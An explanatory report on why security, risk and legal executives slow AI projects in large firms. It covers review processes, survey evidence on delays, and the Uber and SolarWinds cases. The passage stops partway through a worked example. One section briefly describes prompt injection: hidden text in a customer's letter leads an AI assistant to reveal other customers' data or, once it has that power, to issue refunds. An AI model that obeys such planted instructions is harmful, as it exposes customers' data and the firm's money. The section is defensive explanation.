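# Why risk and security executives slow AI deployment in large firms, and how boards and chief executives weigh caution against returns

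## Who can stop an AI project and how a review works

Large firms review a new AI system before employees or customers may use it. Most of this work falls to control functions, which are departments such as security, risk, legal and compliance that check what the rest of the business does. Their heads can slow an AI project, set conditions on it or stop it. They may mistakenly let through a system that leaks data or misleads customers, or hold back one that would have saved money or served customers better. The second mistake is harder to notice because a valuable system that never launched leaves almost no trace, whereas a harmful one tends to cause an incident that people can investigate.

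### The executives

The business sponsor is the executive who wants the AI project and will get the credit for its gains. The sponsor might be the head of customer service or of a lending unit, who reports to the chief executive directly or through other managers and is responsible for revenue, costs or service targets. The sponsor proposes a use case, meaning one specific job for AI, and firms usually approve AI one use case at a time.

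The chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting the firm's systems and data. Most CISOs report to the head of IT, and a minority report to a business leader such as the chief executive or the general counsel, according to *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026). This matters because the head of IT may have promised to deliver a project that the CISO objects to. Firms have traditionally judged CISOs by breaches and audit findings. Many now also judge them on how well they build security into AI projects and on the business value that lower risk makes possible, according to Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, although that value is much harder to count than breaches.

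The chief risk officer (CRO) measures the firm's risks and checks that they stay within agreed limits. Banks have developed the role furthest. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former CRO, told the trade publication Banking Dive that the job is mainly to build the bank's risk management programme and to challenge business leaders when they decide to take risks. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), international guidance written by bank supervisors for banks, recommends that the CRO report directly to the board or its risk committee, hold no other executive job and run nothing that earns revenue. It also recommends that the board or that committee approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and pay. Manufacturers and retailers are under no such expectation, and their CROs may have much less protection.

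General counsels, the top lawyers in their firms, usually report to the chief executive, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's yearly survey (2026). Many of the rest report to the chief financial officer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *New Survey Informs Board Oversight of Chief Legal Officers* criticises that arrangement because the general counsel's duty to keep the firm within the law can conflict with the finance chief's duty to hold down costs. Besides accurate legal advice, chief executives expect strategic advice, business sense and, increasingly, some command of AI. The general counsel is therefore both gatekeeper and business partner, and on an AI project those roles can call for different decisions.

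### The three lines model

Many firms divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, popularised in 2013. Norman Marks quotes the definitions from the current version, dated 8 July 2026, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*. Management, the first line, owns and manages risks and runs the controls. Control functions, the second line, provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance that this works, and may advise but makes no management decisions. Protecht, which sells risk software, says in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) that the business makes decisions, control functions improve them, and internal audit checks how the firm makes them.

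Under the model, the sponsor owns the risk of a data leak because the sponsor chose to run the system that might leak, though newcomers often assume the CISO owns it. The IIA's definitions also don't give control functions a right to refuse anything. When a CISO or CRO can refuse, that power comes mainly from the firm's own decision rights, which are the rules on who may approve, refuse, pause or give an opinion on a given choice.

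The IIA has softened its wording. Marks recalls that in the 2020 version, control functions oversaw the business, set policies and monitored whether people followed them. He prefers the new text because he regards risk management as help with decisions, but he thinks the definition now covers so many departments, including information security, that it no longer distinguishes between them. A CISO's staff operate some controls, such as the system that decides who may open which file, and challenge controls that other people operate, so they act as both builders and judges in an AI review. The Basel Committee keeps the older phrase "three lines of defence" and has a bank's risk function oversee risk-taking, which gives that function a stronger basis for objecting.

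Both versions ask for some independence, because a sponsor who gains from a launch is a poor sole judge of its dangers. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes control functions as supporting the business from far enough away to notice patterns and emerging risks. The Basel Committee goes further and tries to remove the reviewer's stake altogether. It says risk staff should take no part in earning revenue, the business line they oversee should have no say in their pay, and their employer should judge them mainly on their own function's objectives.

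These safeguards also have drawbacks. A reviewer with no stake in the revenue gains little when a good project launches, but may share the blame when a bad one does. The risk of personal legal liability, where it exists, also encourages caution. Keeping reviewers separate from the business also creates suspicion. IANS's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025) describes firms where business staff came to see control functions as constantly trying to catch them in mistakes. The consultancy Bain, which sells advice on reorganising such reviews, adds that some reviewers see themselves as protectors rather than advisers, and that sponsors make this worse by coming to them at the end with a yes-or-no question. A reviewer who knows little about the project will then ask for more information or choose the safer answer. Bain has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible.

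Reviewers can join project discussions and still be independent. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) makes this point about internal audit, and it applies at least as well to control functions, which work more closely with the business. Some banks rotate staff between business and risk jobs. The Basel Committee sees benefits in this, provided nobody later oversees an activity they once ran or helped approve.

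### Risk appetite and risk acceptance

Reviewers need to judge a request against the firm's risk appetite, not just their own unease. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that the board has agreed the firm may take to reach its goals. The Basel Committee's definition adds that a bank should decide this in advance and within its risk capacity, the most risk it could bear given its capital and controls.

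A risk appetite is too general to settle a particular case, so firms translate it into narrower tolerances. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a firm whose appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day and whose tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. A reviewer can check a system against the five-minute limit. But the security chief of a Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations nobody has clearly defined the appetite for cyber risk or how to calculate it. That is one executive's impression, but where it is true, reviewers must decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and two of them may answer the same request differently.

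Quinn and colleagues list four responses to a risk: accept it, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, for instance), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by not going ahead with the activity. They advise firms that choose avoidance to consider the cost of the lost opportunity, which is what firms most easily overlook when they refuse a project.

In their scheme, acceptance is for risks already within tolerance. In everyday corporate use, risk acceptance is a named executive's recorded decision to go ahead despite a known risk, sometimes one that exceeds the limit. The Basel Committee allows for such exceptions at banks but wants the risk function to report material ones to the board and continue to monitor them. Under the three lines model, someone on the business side should sign. A CISO who signs in the sponsor's place takes on a risk without any control over the benefit.

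### One request from intake to sign-off

Suppose a head of customer service wants an AI assistant that reads customer files and drafts replies for staff to check and send. The model runs on a vendor's computers. A request like this typically goes through six steps, though firms name and order them differently, and some run several at once.

At intake, the firm asks what job the assistant will do, whose data it will use, and who will answer for it. Deloitte recommends that each significant use case have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. Requests stall here when the sponsor describes a product instead of a job, or when nobody will accept one of the three roles. Some firms also use intake to give low-risk requests a shorter review (tiered review) or to have an AI council, a standing group of business, technology, risk and legal leaders, rank requests.

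The CISO's team then checks whether the vendor can protect the files. The team sends a questionnaire, reads the vendor's outside audit reports, and finds out which vendor employees could see customer data and whether the vendor rents the model from another company. Much of this step is spent waiting for the vendor's answers, and the sponsor can do little to speed them up.

Privacy staff and lawyers check whether the firm may use the same files for this purpose, given what it told customers when it collected the data. They also negotiate the vendor's terms, including how long it may keep the files, whether it may train models on them, and who pays if something goes wrong. A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms, and the request then waits until someone decides whether the firm can accept them.

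In the risk assessment, the team works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would cost. Quinn and colleagues insist on full scenarios that a team can analyse, rather than general worries such as "a data leak". For example, an employee asks about one customer, the assistant retrieves another customer's file because its search tool does not check access permissions, and the firm must notify regulators. Exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability. With invented figures, a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million loss gives an exposure of $200,000 a year. If tighter permissions cut the chance to 1%, the exposure falls to $40,000, so the fix is worth up to $160,000 a year. If the assistant would also save $1 million a year in staff time, refusing it would probably cost the firm more than the risk.

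Cautious reviewers are right that an expected annual loss can hide the risk of ruin. A one-in-20,000 chance each year of losing $4 billion also comes to $200,000 a year, but that loss would bankrupt many firms. The probabilities are also partly guesses, because new technology has a short record of past incidents. Requests often wait at this stage while departments argue over an estimate that none of them can prove.

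A pilot tests whether the assistant works for a small group of users. Firms with strict rules add model validation, in which people independent of the builders test the model. The pilot can stall if reviewers won't release real files until they see evidence from real files. It can also drag on for months if nobody set a pass mark at the start.

At sign-off, the firm decides who accepts the remaining risk. By then, the security, privacy, legal and risk teams may each have approved the project on condition that the others do too, and the request waits for someone with the authority to make the overall decision. Deloitte recommends drawing up a decision-rights map beforehand that names who can approve deployment, who can pause or restrict the system, and who only needs to be consulted or informed.

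### Veto, delay, condition and advice

Sponsors tend to say that "risk blocked it" whatever happened, but four quite different things can lie behind the complaint.

A formal veto lets a named officer stop a project unless someone higher up, usually the chief executive or the board, reverses the decision. The Basel Committee notes that a chief risk officer (CRO) who approves a loan as a member of a bank's credit committee may find it awkward to criticize that loan later, so some banks let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. The same reasoning applies to reviewers of AI systems, who must keep monitoring the systems after the firm launches them. Holmquist says that banking has moved away from the veto and that a CRO should now lead "by influence, not by authority".

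A project can be delayed without anyone rejecting it. Some delays are deliberate. The Basel Committee, for example, recommends that a bank hold back a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risk. That delay has a reason, and it ends when the processes are in place. Other projects are delayed because they are waiting in a queue or because nobody has answered a question about them. This kind of delay is harder for a sponsor to fight than a veto, because there is no decision to appeal.

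A reviewer can also approve a project with conditions. The CISO might agree to the assistant if it sees only the files its user may already open, and if the firm logs every retrieval. Most conditions hinder a project much less than a refusal would. Some defeat its purpose, as when a reviewer permits the assistant but bars it from customer files.

The power to advise leaves the decision with the sponsor, who may override the advice and record a risk acceptance. It is formally the weakest of the four powers, but a written warning still influences sponsors because few executives want to be on record as having overridden a warning that later proves correct.

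### Why AI is harder to review than ordinary software

Bain argues that AI increases the speed and scale of familiar risks rather than inherently creating new forms of customer harm. This is a fair description of the harms, but it is less useful for understanding the review process, which firms designed for software that behaves the same way from day to day.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testing gives an error rate rather than a pass or fail. If testers check 300 drafts and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100 serious mistakes a day at 10,000 drafts a day. Someone has to decide what rate is tolerable, a choice that ordinary software reviews seldom require so explicitly.

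Vendors also update their models, retire old versions and adjust the safety filters, sometimes with little notice, so the assistant that staff use in the autumn may not be the one that reviewers tested in the spring. A firm can ask for a fixed version or advance warning, and it can repeat its tests after each change. All of these measures require reviewers to keep spending time on a project after they approve it.

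Older office software often ran on the firm's own machines, and a reviewer could see where a file went. The assistant sends passages from customer files to the vendor with each request. Other cloud software does this too, but employees can put almost anything into a prompt, so the reviewer cannot list in advance what will leave the firm. Incoming files are also a risk, since a customer's letter might contain a hidden line telling the assistant to reveal other customers' details. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system mistakes text in a page, message or file for an instruction. It can happen because a language model takes in commands and data as one stream of text, whereas programmers can usually keep them apart in conventional software.

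The risk rises again when the system is an AI agent, which takes actions in software, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited human direction. While the assistant only drafts replies, an employee can catch a bad one. If the sponsor later lets it send replies and issue refunds without that check, an instruction hidden in a customer's letter could make it pay out money. Deloitte therefore wants firms to decide beforehand which actions need human approval and which events should pause the agent, and to watch for unusual data access or tool use while it runs. The sponsor may regard the move from drafting to sending as part of the same project, since it may require changing only one setting in the vendor's product, but the reviewer treats it as a new use case.

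## What surveys show about how much security and risk concerns delay AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 consistently find that security concerns have slowed AI projects, and there is little reason to doubt that this happens. It is much less certain how much of the delay comes from a CISO, CRO or general counsel, because the surveys cover concerns and delays but hardly ever who caused the delays. Most sponsors also sell products or advice for the problem they measure.

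### What each survey measured

Apono, an access-control company that is now part of 1Password, surveyed security staff, and nearly all of them said that security and data concerns had slowed AI agents, added scrutiny or reduced their scope, according to Avner (2026), in *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI*. AvePoint's *The State of AI* (2025) covers generative AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, ranks the obstacles to AI agents using a survey described in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey. KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026) and a survey for the software company Splunk, summarised in Salivio's *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags* (2026), deal with security departments' own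 use of AI.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apono, from Avner | Access controls for people and AI agents | 250 senior security staff at organisations with 250 or more employees, December 2025 | Have security and data concerns affected AI agent projects? | 77% moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny; 21% significant delays or reduced scope |
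| AvePoint, 2025 | Data security and governance software | 775 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes | Did data security or data management problems delay AI assistants, and for how long? | 81% had a delay; the average was 5.8 months |
| McKinsey, from Stanford HAI | Management consulting, including on AI risk | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | What are the main obstacles to fully scaling AI agents? | 62% chose security and risk concerns |
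| KPMG, 2026 | Security consulting and services | 310 security leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | How far does your security programme use AI? | 24% fully; 53% in part |
| Splunk, from Salivio | Security software | 650 CISOs in nine countries, July to August 2025 | Have you deployed AI agents in security operations? | 6% fully |

### Why a security concern does not show who caused a delay

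In Apono's 77%, a firm that added one review meeting and launched on time counts the same as one that launched two months late. The 21% likewise combines long delays with smaller projects, so the survey doesn't show how many firms launched late. All 250 respondents work in security, so it also leaves out the sponsors who waited for approval. Every respondent agreed that an attack on AI agents would do more damage than a traditional cyberattack, and such unanimity usually means the question was hard to disagree with. Apono's chief executive nevertheless concluded that CISOs "are pressing the brakes".

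A day after the release, Avner (2026) argued in *Agentic AI Risk Survey* that firms should give agents temporary access limited to each task, which is what Apono sells. The download page for Apono's *The 2026 State of Agentic AI Cyber Risk Report* (2026) offers readers a meeting about their own exposure. Apono hired an outside research firm, and its commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, but sponsors have a say in the questions and choose the headline. Other security vendors have produced quite different numbers. Okta sells identity checks, and 69% of the 150 IT and security decision-makers in its *Survey* (2026) said that security concerns were slowing AI agents. Salt Security (2026), which sells API security, announced that almost half of organisations had delayed AI over the security of their APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Averaging the three results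 would make no sense because each company asked about something different.

AvePoint's survey is more useful because it included a question on how long the delays lasted. The most common answer was three to six months, and about one organisation in twenty reported more than a year. A third of respondents worked in government and about a third at organisations with 50 to 500 employees, so the results only partly describe large companies.

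AvePoint also asked the 664 respondents who had slowed a rollout to rate six possible reasons. Inaccurate output came first, with 68.7% rating it highly or extremely impactful, followed by data security at 68.5%. The lowest was the lack of a plan for managing change, at 61.4%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the top two are too close to rank. Respondents seem to have rated nearly every reason as important. AvePoint still concluded that data security was the top reason and that cost and returns were not the issue, although 61.9% had rated licence costs as highly or extremely impactful. On its promotional page for *The State of AI*, AvePoint also advertises that 86% delayed AI by up to a year. In the report, 86% is the share that slowed a rollout for any of the reasons, and 81% is the share that delayed one over data problems.

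The follow-up, AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), got very different figures from two differently worded questions. Of its 750 respondents, 86% said that data security or data management risks had delayed their AI agents, by about six months on average. When asked what they had done about security concerns with agents, no more than about 40% of the same people said they had delayed a rollout. The first question also covered data management, which may explain some of the gap. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how often firms chose to delay in response to a security problem.

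Survey respondents may accurately report security delays that have little to do with a security executive. Suppose a firm is about to launch an AI assistant that searches its shared drives, and a tester discovers that every employee can open the salary files. The firm spends four months correcting permissions. A respondent would rightly report a four-month delay over data security, but the cause was years of neglected file permissions. The CISO refused nothing, and the project's sponsor may have wanted the repair just as much. Without a reviewer, the firm might have launched four months earlier and exposed salary data to all its employees.

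Stanford HAI's 62% is the share of respondents who counted security and risk among the main obstacles, not the share who were unable to proceed. The percentages for all the obstacles add up to about 300, so respondents could choose several, and on average they chose about three. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely* (2026), Frank Balonis, the CISO of the data-security company Kiteworks, treats the 62% as firms that were unable to proceed and says the other 38% have "cleared the barrier". The 38% are the firms that didn't choose security and risk, and some of them may have no agents at all.

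Balonis also writes that the share of organisations with three to five AI incidents a year rose from 30% to 50%. Those percentages cover only the organisations that reported any incident, which were 8% of the sample, or roughly 40. Across the whole sample, the share rose from about 2% to 4%. This is a weak basis for telling a chief executive that fast adoption is causing more incidents.

McKinsey came closer to measuring whether control work slows launches when it asked how responsible-AI policies, a firm's internal rules for safe and fair use, had affected respondents' organisations. Stanford HAI reports that 16% chose slower time to market and 19% chose faster, both up from the year before. The respondents work in AI governance, risk or investment, so some were judging their own policies, perhaps generously. Still, the answers don't suggest that such policies usually slow a firm down.

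KPMG's and Splunk's figures concern AI inside the security department, where the CISO is in effect the business sponsor, so they can't show that a CISO held up anyone else's project. They do show that CISOs have moved slowly even with tools that would benefit their own teams. KPMG reports that the most persistent barrier there is doubt about whether AI output is accurate, reliable and explainable. This suggests that many CISOs have real doubts about the technology, though it could also reflect a profession that is cautious about everything. A KPMG partner says that "many companies still perceive the CISO as a business blocker", but KPMG's published findings don't include a figure for how many do. Splunk's fieldwork is also more than a year old, which is a long time for AI agents.

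### Other reasons AI projects are slow

When AvePoint asked in 2026 what made AI agents difficult to roll out, data quality came first, proving the return on investment second, and reporting and auditing third. Data security was fourth. In McKinsey's survey of obstacles to agents, 38% of respondents chose technical limitations, 38% regulatory uncertainty, 34% budgets and 32% unclear or insufficient business value.

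Running costs matter too. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. About 20% said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and only 37% credited AI with any contribution to profit. When a sponsor can't show a gain, neither the sponsor nor the reviewers have much reason to hurry a request through review.

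Many of these causes overlap with security and risk. Inaccurate output can lead a CRO to object, and it can also lead the sponsor to give up before the CRO has read the request. A shortage of AI skills in the security team causes a long queue, which a sponsor will see as obstruction and the CISO as understaffing. Connecting an AI system to an old customer database is an engineering job that also raises the question of who may see the records. The survey percentages therefore cannot show how much of the delay is due to security.

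The answers also depend on who is asked. In McKinsey's survey on AI trust, respondents with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment put security first. When McKinsey asked thousands of business leaders what was holding back AI agents, they named change management and departments that work in isolation, according to SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem*. People seem to name the problems they work on. But McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization*, which draws on a survey of more than 10,000 leaders, lists both organisational problems and regulatory, ethical and legal risk among the top barriers to AI in general.

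### How far large firms have adopted AI

Large firms have continued to expand their use of AI despite these concerns. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI across the enterprise. Among these respondents, the share scaling AI agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Large firms tend to have bigger control functions and more formal reviews, so they would probably lag behind smaller firms if review were the main thing slowing AI. But they also have more money and engineers, which could make up for slow reviews, so the comparison is only modest evidence against the idea that control functions hold AI back.

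Stricter measures of AI adoption give lower figures. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed firms, and used a language model to score each company's statements about AI from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5, meaning that AI was embedded across the business and central to its strategy. Another 10% scored 4, meaning that they used AI in production and stated financial expectations for it. The combined share was 21%, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the firms with deep integration. The 21% probably understates actual use, because a company that uses AI widely but tells investors little about the financial effect may score only 3.

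Yu and colleagues also cite the US Census Bureau, which does not sell AI products. In late April 2026, 19.8% of US firms told the bureau they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 35.3% in late March. The overall share was 10% in October 2025, when the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. It broadened the question in November, so part of the increase comes from the new wording.

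A low adoption rate can't show that anyone was held back, because it may mean either that reviewers refused many requests or that managers made few. Yu and colleagues offer explanations that don't involve control functions: AI is not yet accurate enough for many tasks at a reasonable cost, and firms must reorganise work and retrain people before they profit from it. They also cite theoretical work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who argue that gradual adoption can be best when a new technology might do serious damage, because people can learn how dangerous it is before every industry depends on it. Their argument concerns whole economies, and a single firm that waits may lose customers to one that didn't. Still, it suggests that some delay is worthwhile, and this benefit is left out when surveys count every delay as a loss.

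### Where CISOs and chief executives disagree

In 2025, NTT DATA, an IT services company that sells AI and security work, asked CISOs and chief executives some of the same questions. The journalist Quinn reports in *CISO Scepticism is Clouding CEO's GenAI Ambitions* that 54% of CISOs worried that internal guidelines on responsibility for generative AI were unclear, compared with 20% of chief executives. The two groups differed less on whether the firm's AI and security strategies were aligned, with 51% of chief executives and 38% of CISOs thinking they were. Quinn doesn't give the number of people in each group, so the true gaps could be somewhat larger or smaller.

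The CISOs may be better informed about the guidelines. NTT DATA found that 72% of organisations had no formal policy on generative AI. A chief executive who believes clear rules exist will tend to see a slow review as obstruction, while a CISO with no rule to apply will keep asking for more information. Both could be acting reasonably on what they know.

Quinn also reports that 45% of CISOs in the survey felt negative about further adoption and that 67% of chief executives planned significant investment, but these figures are less suited to a comparison because a person can feel negative about adoption and still plan to invest in it. Among the security leaders with negative views, 81% still expected generative AI to improve efficiency, security and profits, so most of them seem to have seen value in AI but objected to how their firms were introducing it. Security leaders also named problems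 that approving a project would not fix. Nearly seven in ten CISOs said their teams lacked the necessary skills, and 88% of security leaders said old technology was affecting their firm's readiness. NTT DATA did not measure how many projects had been late or which executive had delayed them.

### What a good measurement would need

Firms could measure these delays better from their own approval records than from people's opinions. A useful log would show when each request arrived, how risky the firm judged it to be, and when it entered and left each stage of review. It would also show who had to act next at each point, and whether the request was approved, approved with conditions, refused or withdrawn. The firm could then calculate the typical wait at each stage and the share of requests that reviewers refused.

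Recording who had to act next helps show what caused a delay. Suppose a hypothetical project spends ten weeks in security review. The vendor takes seven weeks to answer a questionnaire, the request waits two weeks in the reviewers' queue, and the review itself takes one. A survey respondent would report a ten-week security delay. Hiring more reviewers would save about two weeks, and the firm might gain more by keeping a list of vendors it has already checked.

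Even a complete log would miss requests that sponsors never make because they expect a refusal, and tools that employees adopt without asking. It also would not show whether a delay was worthwhile. To judge that, the firm would need to track the incidents and returns of approved projects, and use similar projects elsewhere to estimate how the refused ones might have performed. It could also introduce a faster review in some divisions before others and compare the results, which would separate the effect of the review from the effects of poor data or weak demand.

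No large firm appears to have published such a log. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) comes closest in form. It models AI projects dropping out at six successive stages: model selection, integration, governance, workflow redesign, adoption and realised value. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, says the rates at each stage are illustrative. The model reproduces the small share of projects that field studies find successful, but many other combinations of rates would do the same. For example, about 5% of projects would survive if every stage let through 60%, or if governance let through 10% and each of the other stages 86%. Governance is by far the largest obstacle only in the second case, and telling the two cases apart would take real counts from each stage.

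## How the Uber and SolarWinds cases shaped security chiefs' incentives

A CISO who objects to an AI project may be worried about the firm, their own career, or both. Two US cases drew attention to the personal risk. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief of two crimes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, sued the CISO of the software company SolarWinds but dropped the case two years later. Neither case involved AI or punished anyone for approving a risky project. They still matter to AI reviews because a CISO who expects personal trouble after an incident has a reason to avoid any project that might cause one.

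### The 2016 breach at Uber

Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, as chief security officer in April 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was already investigating the company. In 2014 a hacker had used a login key found in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site for storing software, to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. In May 2015 the FTC demanded details of any other unauthorised access to user data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Sullivan supervised Uber's answers, and on 4 November 2016 he testified to the agency under oath about the company's data security.

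Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money. They had got into the company's private GitHub account and found the same type of key. They took records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The stolen data was unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that it encrypted such data.

Judge McKeown (2025) writes in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that Sullivan and some colleagues then tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for reporting security flaws, and falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell the general counsel. He also approved new statements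 to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, took over in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and taking steps to conceal it. The charges carried a combined maximum of eight years in prison, and prosecutors asked for 15 months (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*). The law firm Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph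 Sullivan* incorrectly gives the probation as three months. Wernick (2025), in *Former Chief Security Officer's Sentence for Covering Up Data Breach Affirmed*, cites the court's judgment for the three-year term.

### What the Sullivan verdict established

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld both convictions in March 2025. Sullivan had argued that the agreement with the hackers authorised their access after the fact, so he had no felony to conceal. The court ruled that authorisation must exist at the time of access. Otherwise, it noted, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on retroactive permission as part of the deal. The court did not decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

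Sullivan also argued that the jury should have considered whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. He conceded that Uber had such a duty, and under US law a person can be guilty of causing someone else to commit an offence. In November 2025 the court issued an amended opinion, which Sullivan's lawyers reproduce in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), that no longer decided whether the trial judge had made a mistake on this point. It held that any mistake was harmless, because a jury that found Sullivan had withheld information to influence the FTC would also have found that he caused Uber to break its duty. A CISO therefore can't count on being protected because reporting is the legal department's job. Sullivan's direct appeal ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (*Order List*, 2026), which is not a ruling on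 the merits.

Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the courts convicted him of "the crime of doing his job". They point out that Kalanick approved the payment, and they say that 31 other employees knew of the incident, including an in-house lawyer who managed the FTC matter. Prosecutors, however, say that Sullivan hid the breach from all the lawyers handling that matter. The petition also quotes the sentencing judge, who regarded the payment and the agreement as "part of the ability to solve the problem" rather than as a cover-up. The petition is advocacy, but it helps explain why many security professionals think Uber made Sullivan a scapegoat. It doesn't excuse the false statements to the FTC and to Khosrowshahi.

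The jury convicted Sullivan for concealing a breach from the FTC. The verdict did not make it a crime to suffer a breach, have weak security or approve a system that hackers later exploit. If Sullivan had made sure the FTC heard about the breach in November 2016, prosecutors would have had no concealment to charge. The case therefore gives a CISO a strong reason to report incidents honestly and very little reason to refuse an AI project.

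### The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In 2020 hackers slipped malicious code into an update of Orion, SolarWinds' main product, which gave them a possible way into thousands of customers' systems. Many experts attribute the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for defrauding investors by overstating the quality of SolarWinds' security and understating known risks. The SEC had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual CISO, according to Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, in *SolarWinds Dismissed*. (Shareholders separately sued the company's directors over their oversight of security.)

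Much of the suit concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described the company's password rules, access controls and other security practices. The SEC also objected to press releases, blog posts, warnings to investors and the company's first report of the attack, and argued that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case in July 2024. He found the press releases and blog posts too vague to count as fraud, and he thought the SEC was judging the first report of the attack with hindsight. He also held that accounting controls protect the integrity of a company's financial transactions and do not cover flaws in its software. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* notes that he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead against both the company and Brown. At that stage a judge decides only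 whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so he did not find that the statement was false.

The SEC's remaining claim, about access controls and passwords, weakened in 2025 when the SEC agreed that SolarWinds had assigned access by role and enforced password complexity during the period in question. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the agency made the decision "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), Brown and SolarWinds gave up any right to recover their legal fees from the government.

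The case ended without a court finding that Brown had done anything wrong or a trial clearing him. The 2024 ruling suggests that a CISO can face a fraud claim over an inaccurate public description of the firm's security. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that other regulators and private plaintiffs may bring such claims even if the SEC stops pursuing them, and that the SEC's priorities could change again under another administration. Brown also spent more than two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped the case, which other CISOs could reasonably see as a punishment in itself.

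If a firm's website promises that employees can open only the customer records they need for their work, launching an AI assistant that ignores file permissions would make that promise false. A CISO who objects protects the firm and its customers as well as the CISO's own position.

### How security chiefs reacted

Sullivan's case was probably the first criminal prosecution of a security executive over the handling of a breach, and it divided the profession, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). The Record reports that the sentencing judge received 186 letters, including 50 from CISOs, who warned that a prison term would have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The SolarWinds suit raised a related worry that security teams would search less thoroughly for weaknesses if the SEC could later use their findings against them.

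The letters show that CISOs were worried, but not that anyone approved fewer projects as a result. People wrote them to help a colleague avoid prison, so they probably described the danger in strong terms. Fear of blame can also lead executives to hide incidents instead of preventing them, but the Sullivan verdict discourages this by making it far more dangerous. By late 2026 an honest CISO had less to fear from the law than in late 2023. Sullivan had avoided prison, and the SEC had dropped its case against Brown. CISOs still had the more ordinary fear of losing their job or reputation after an incident.

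### A worked example of one-sided incentives

That ordinary fear can lead to bad decisions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI project would earn the firm $10 million and carries a 2% chance of an incident that costs $100 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the project is worth $8 million on average, and the firm should approve it if it could survive the $100 million loss.

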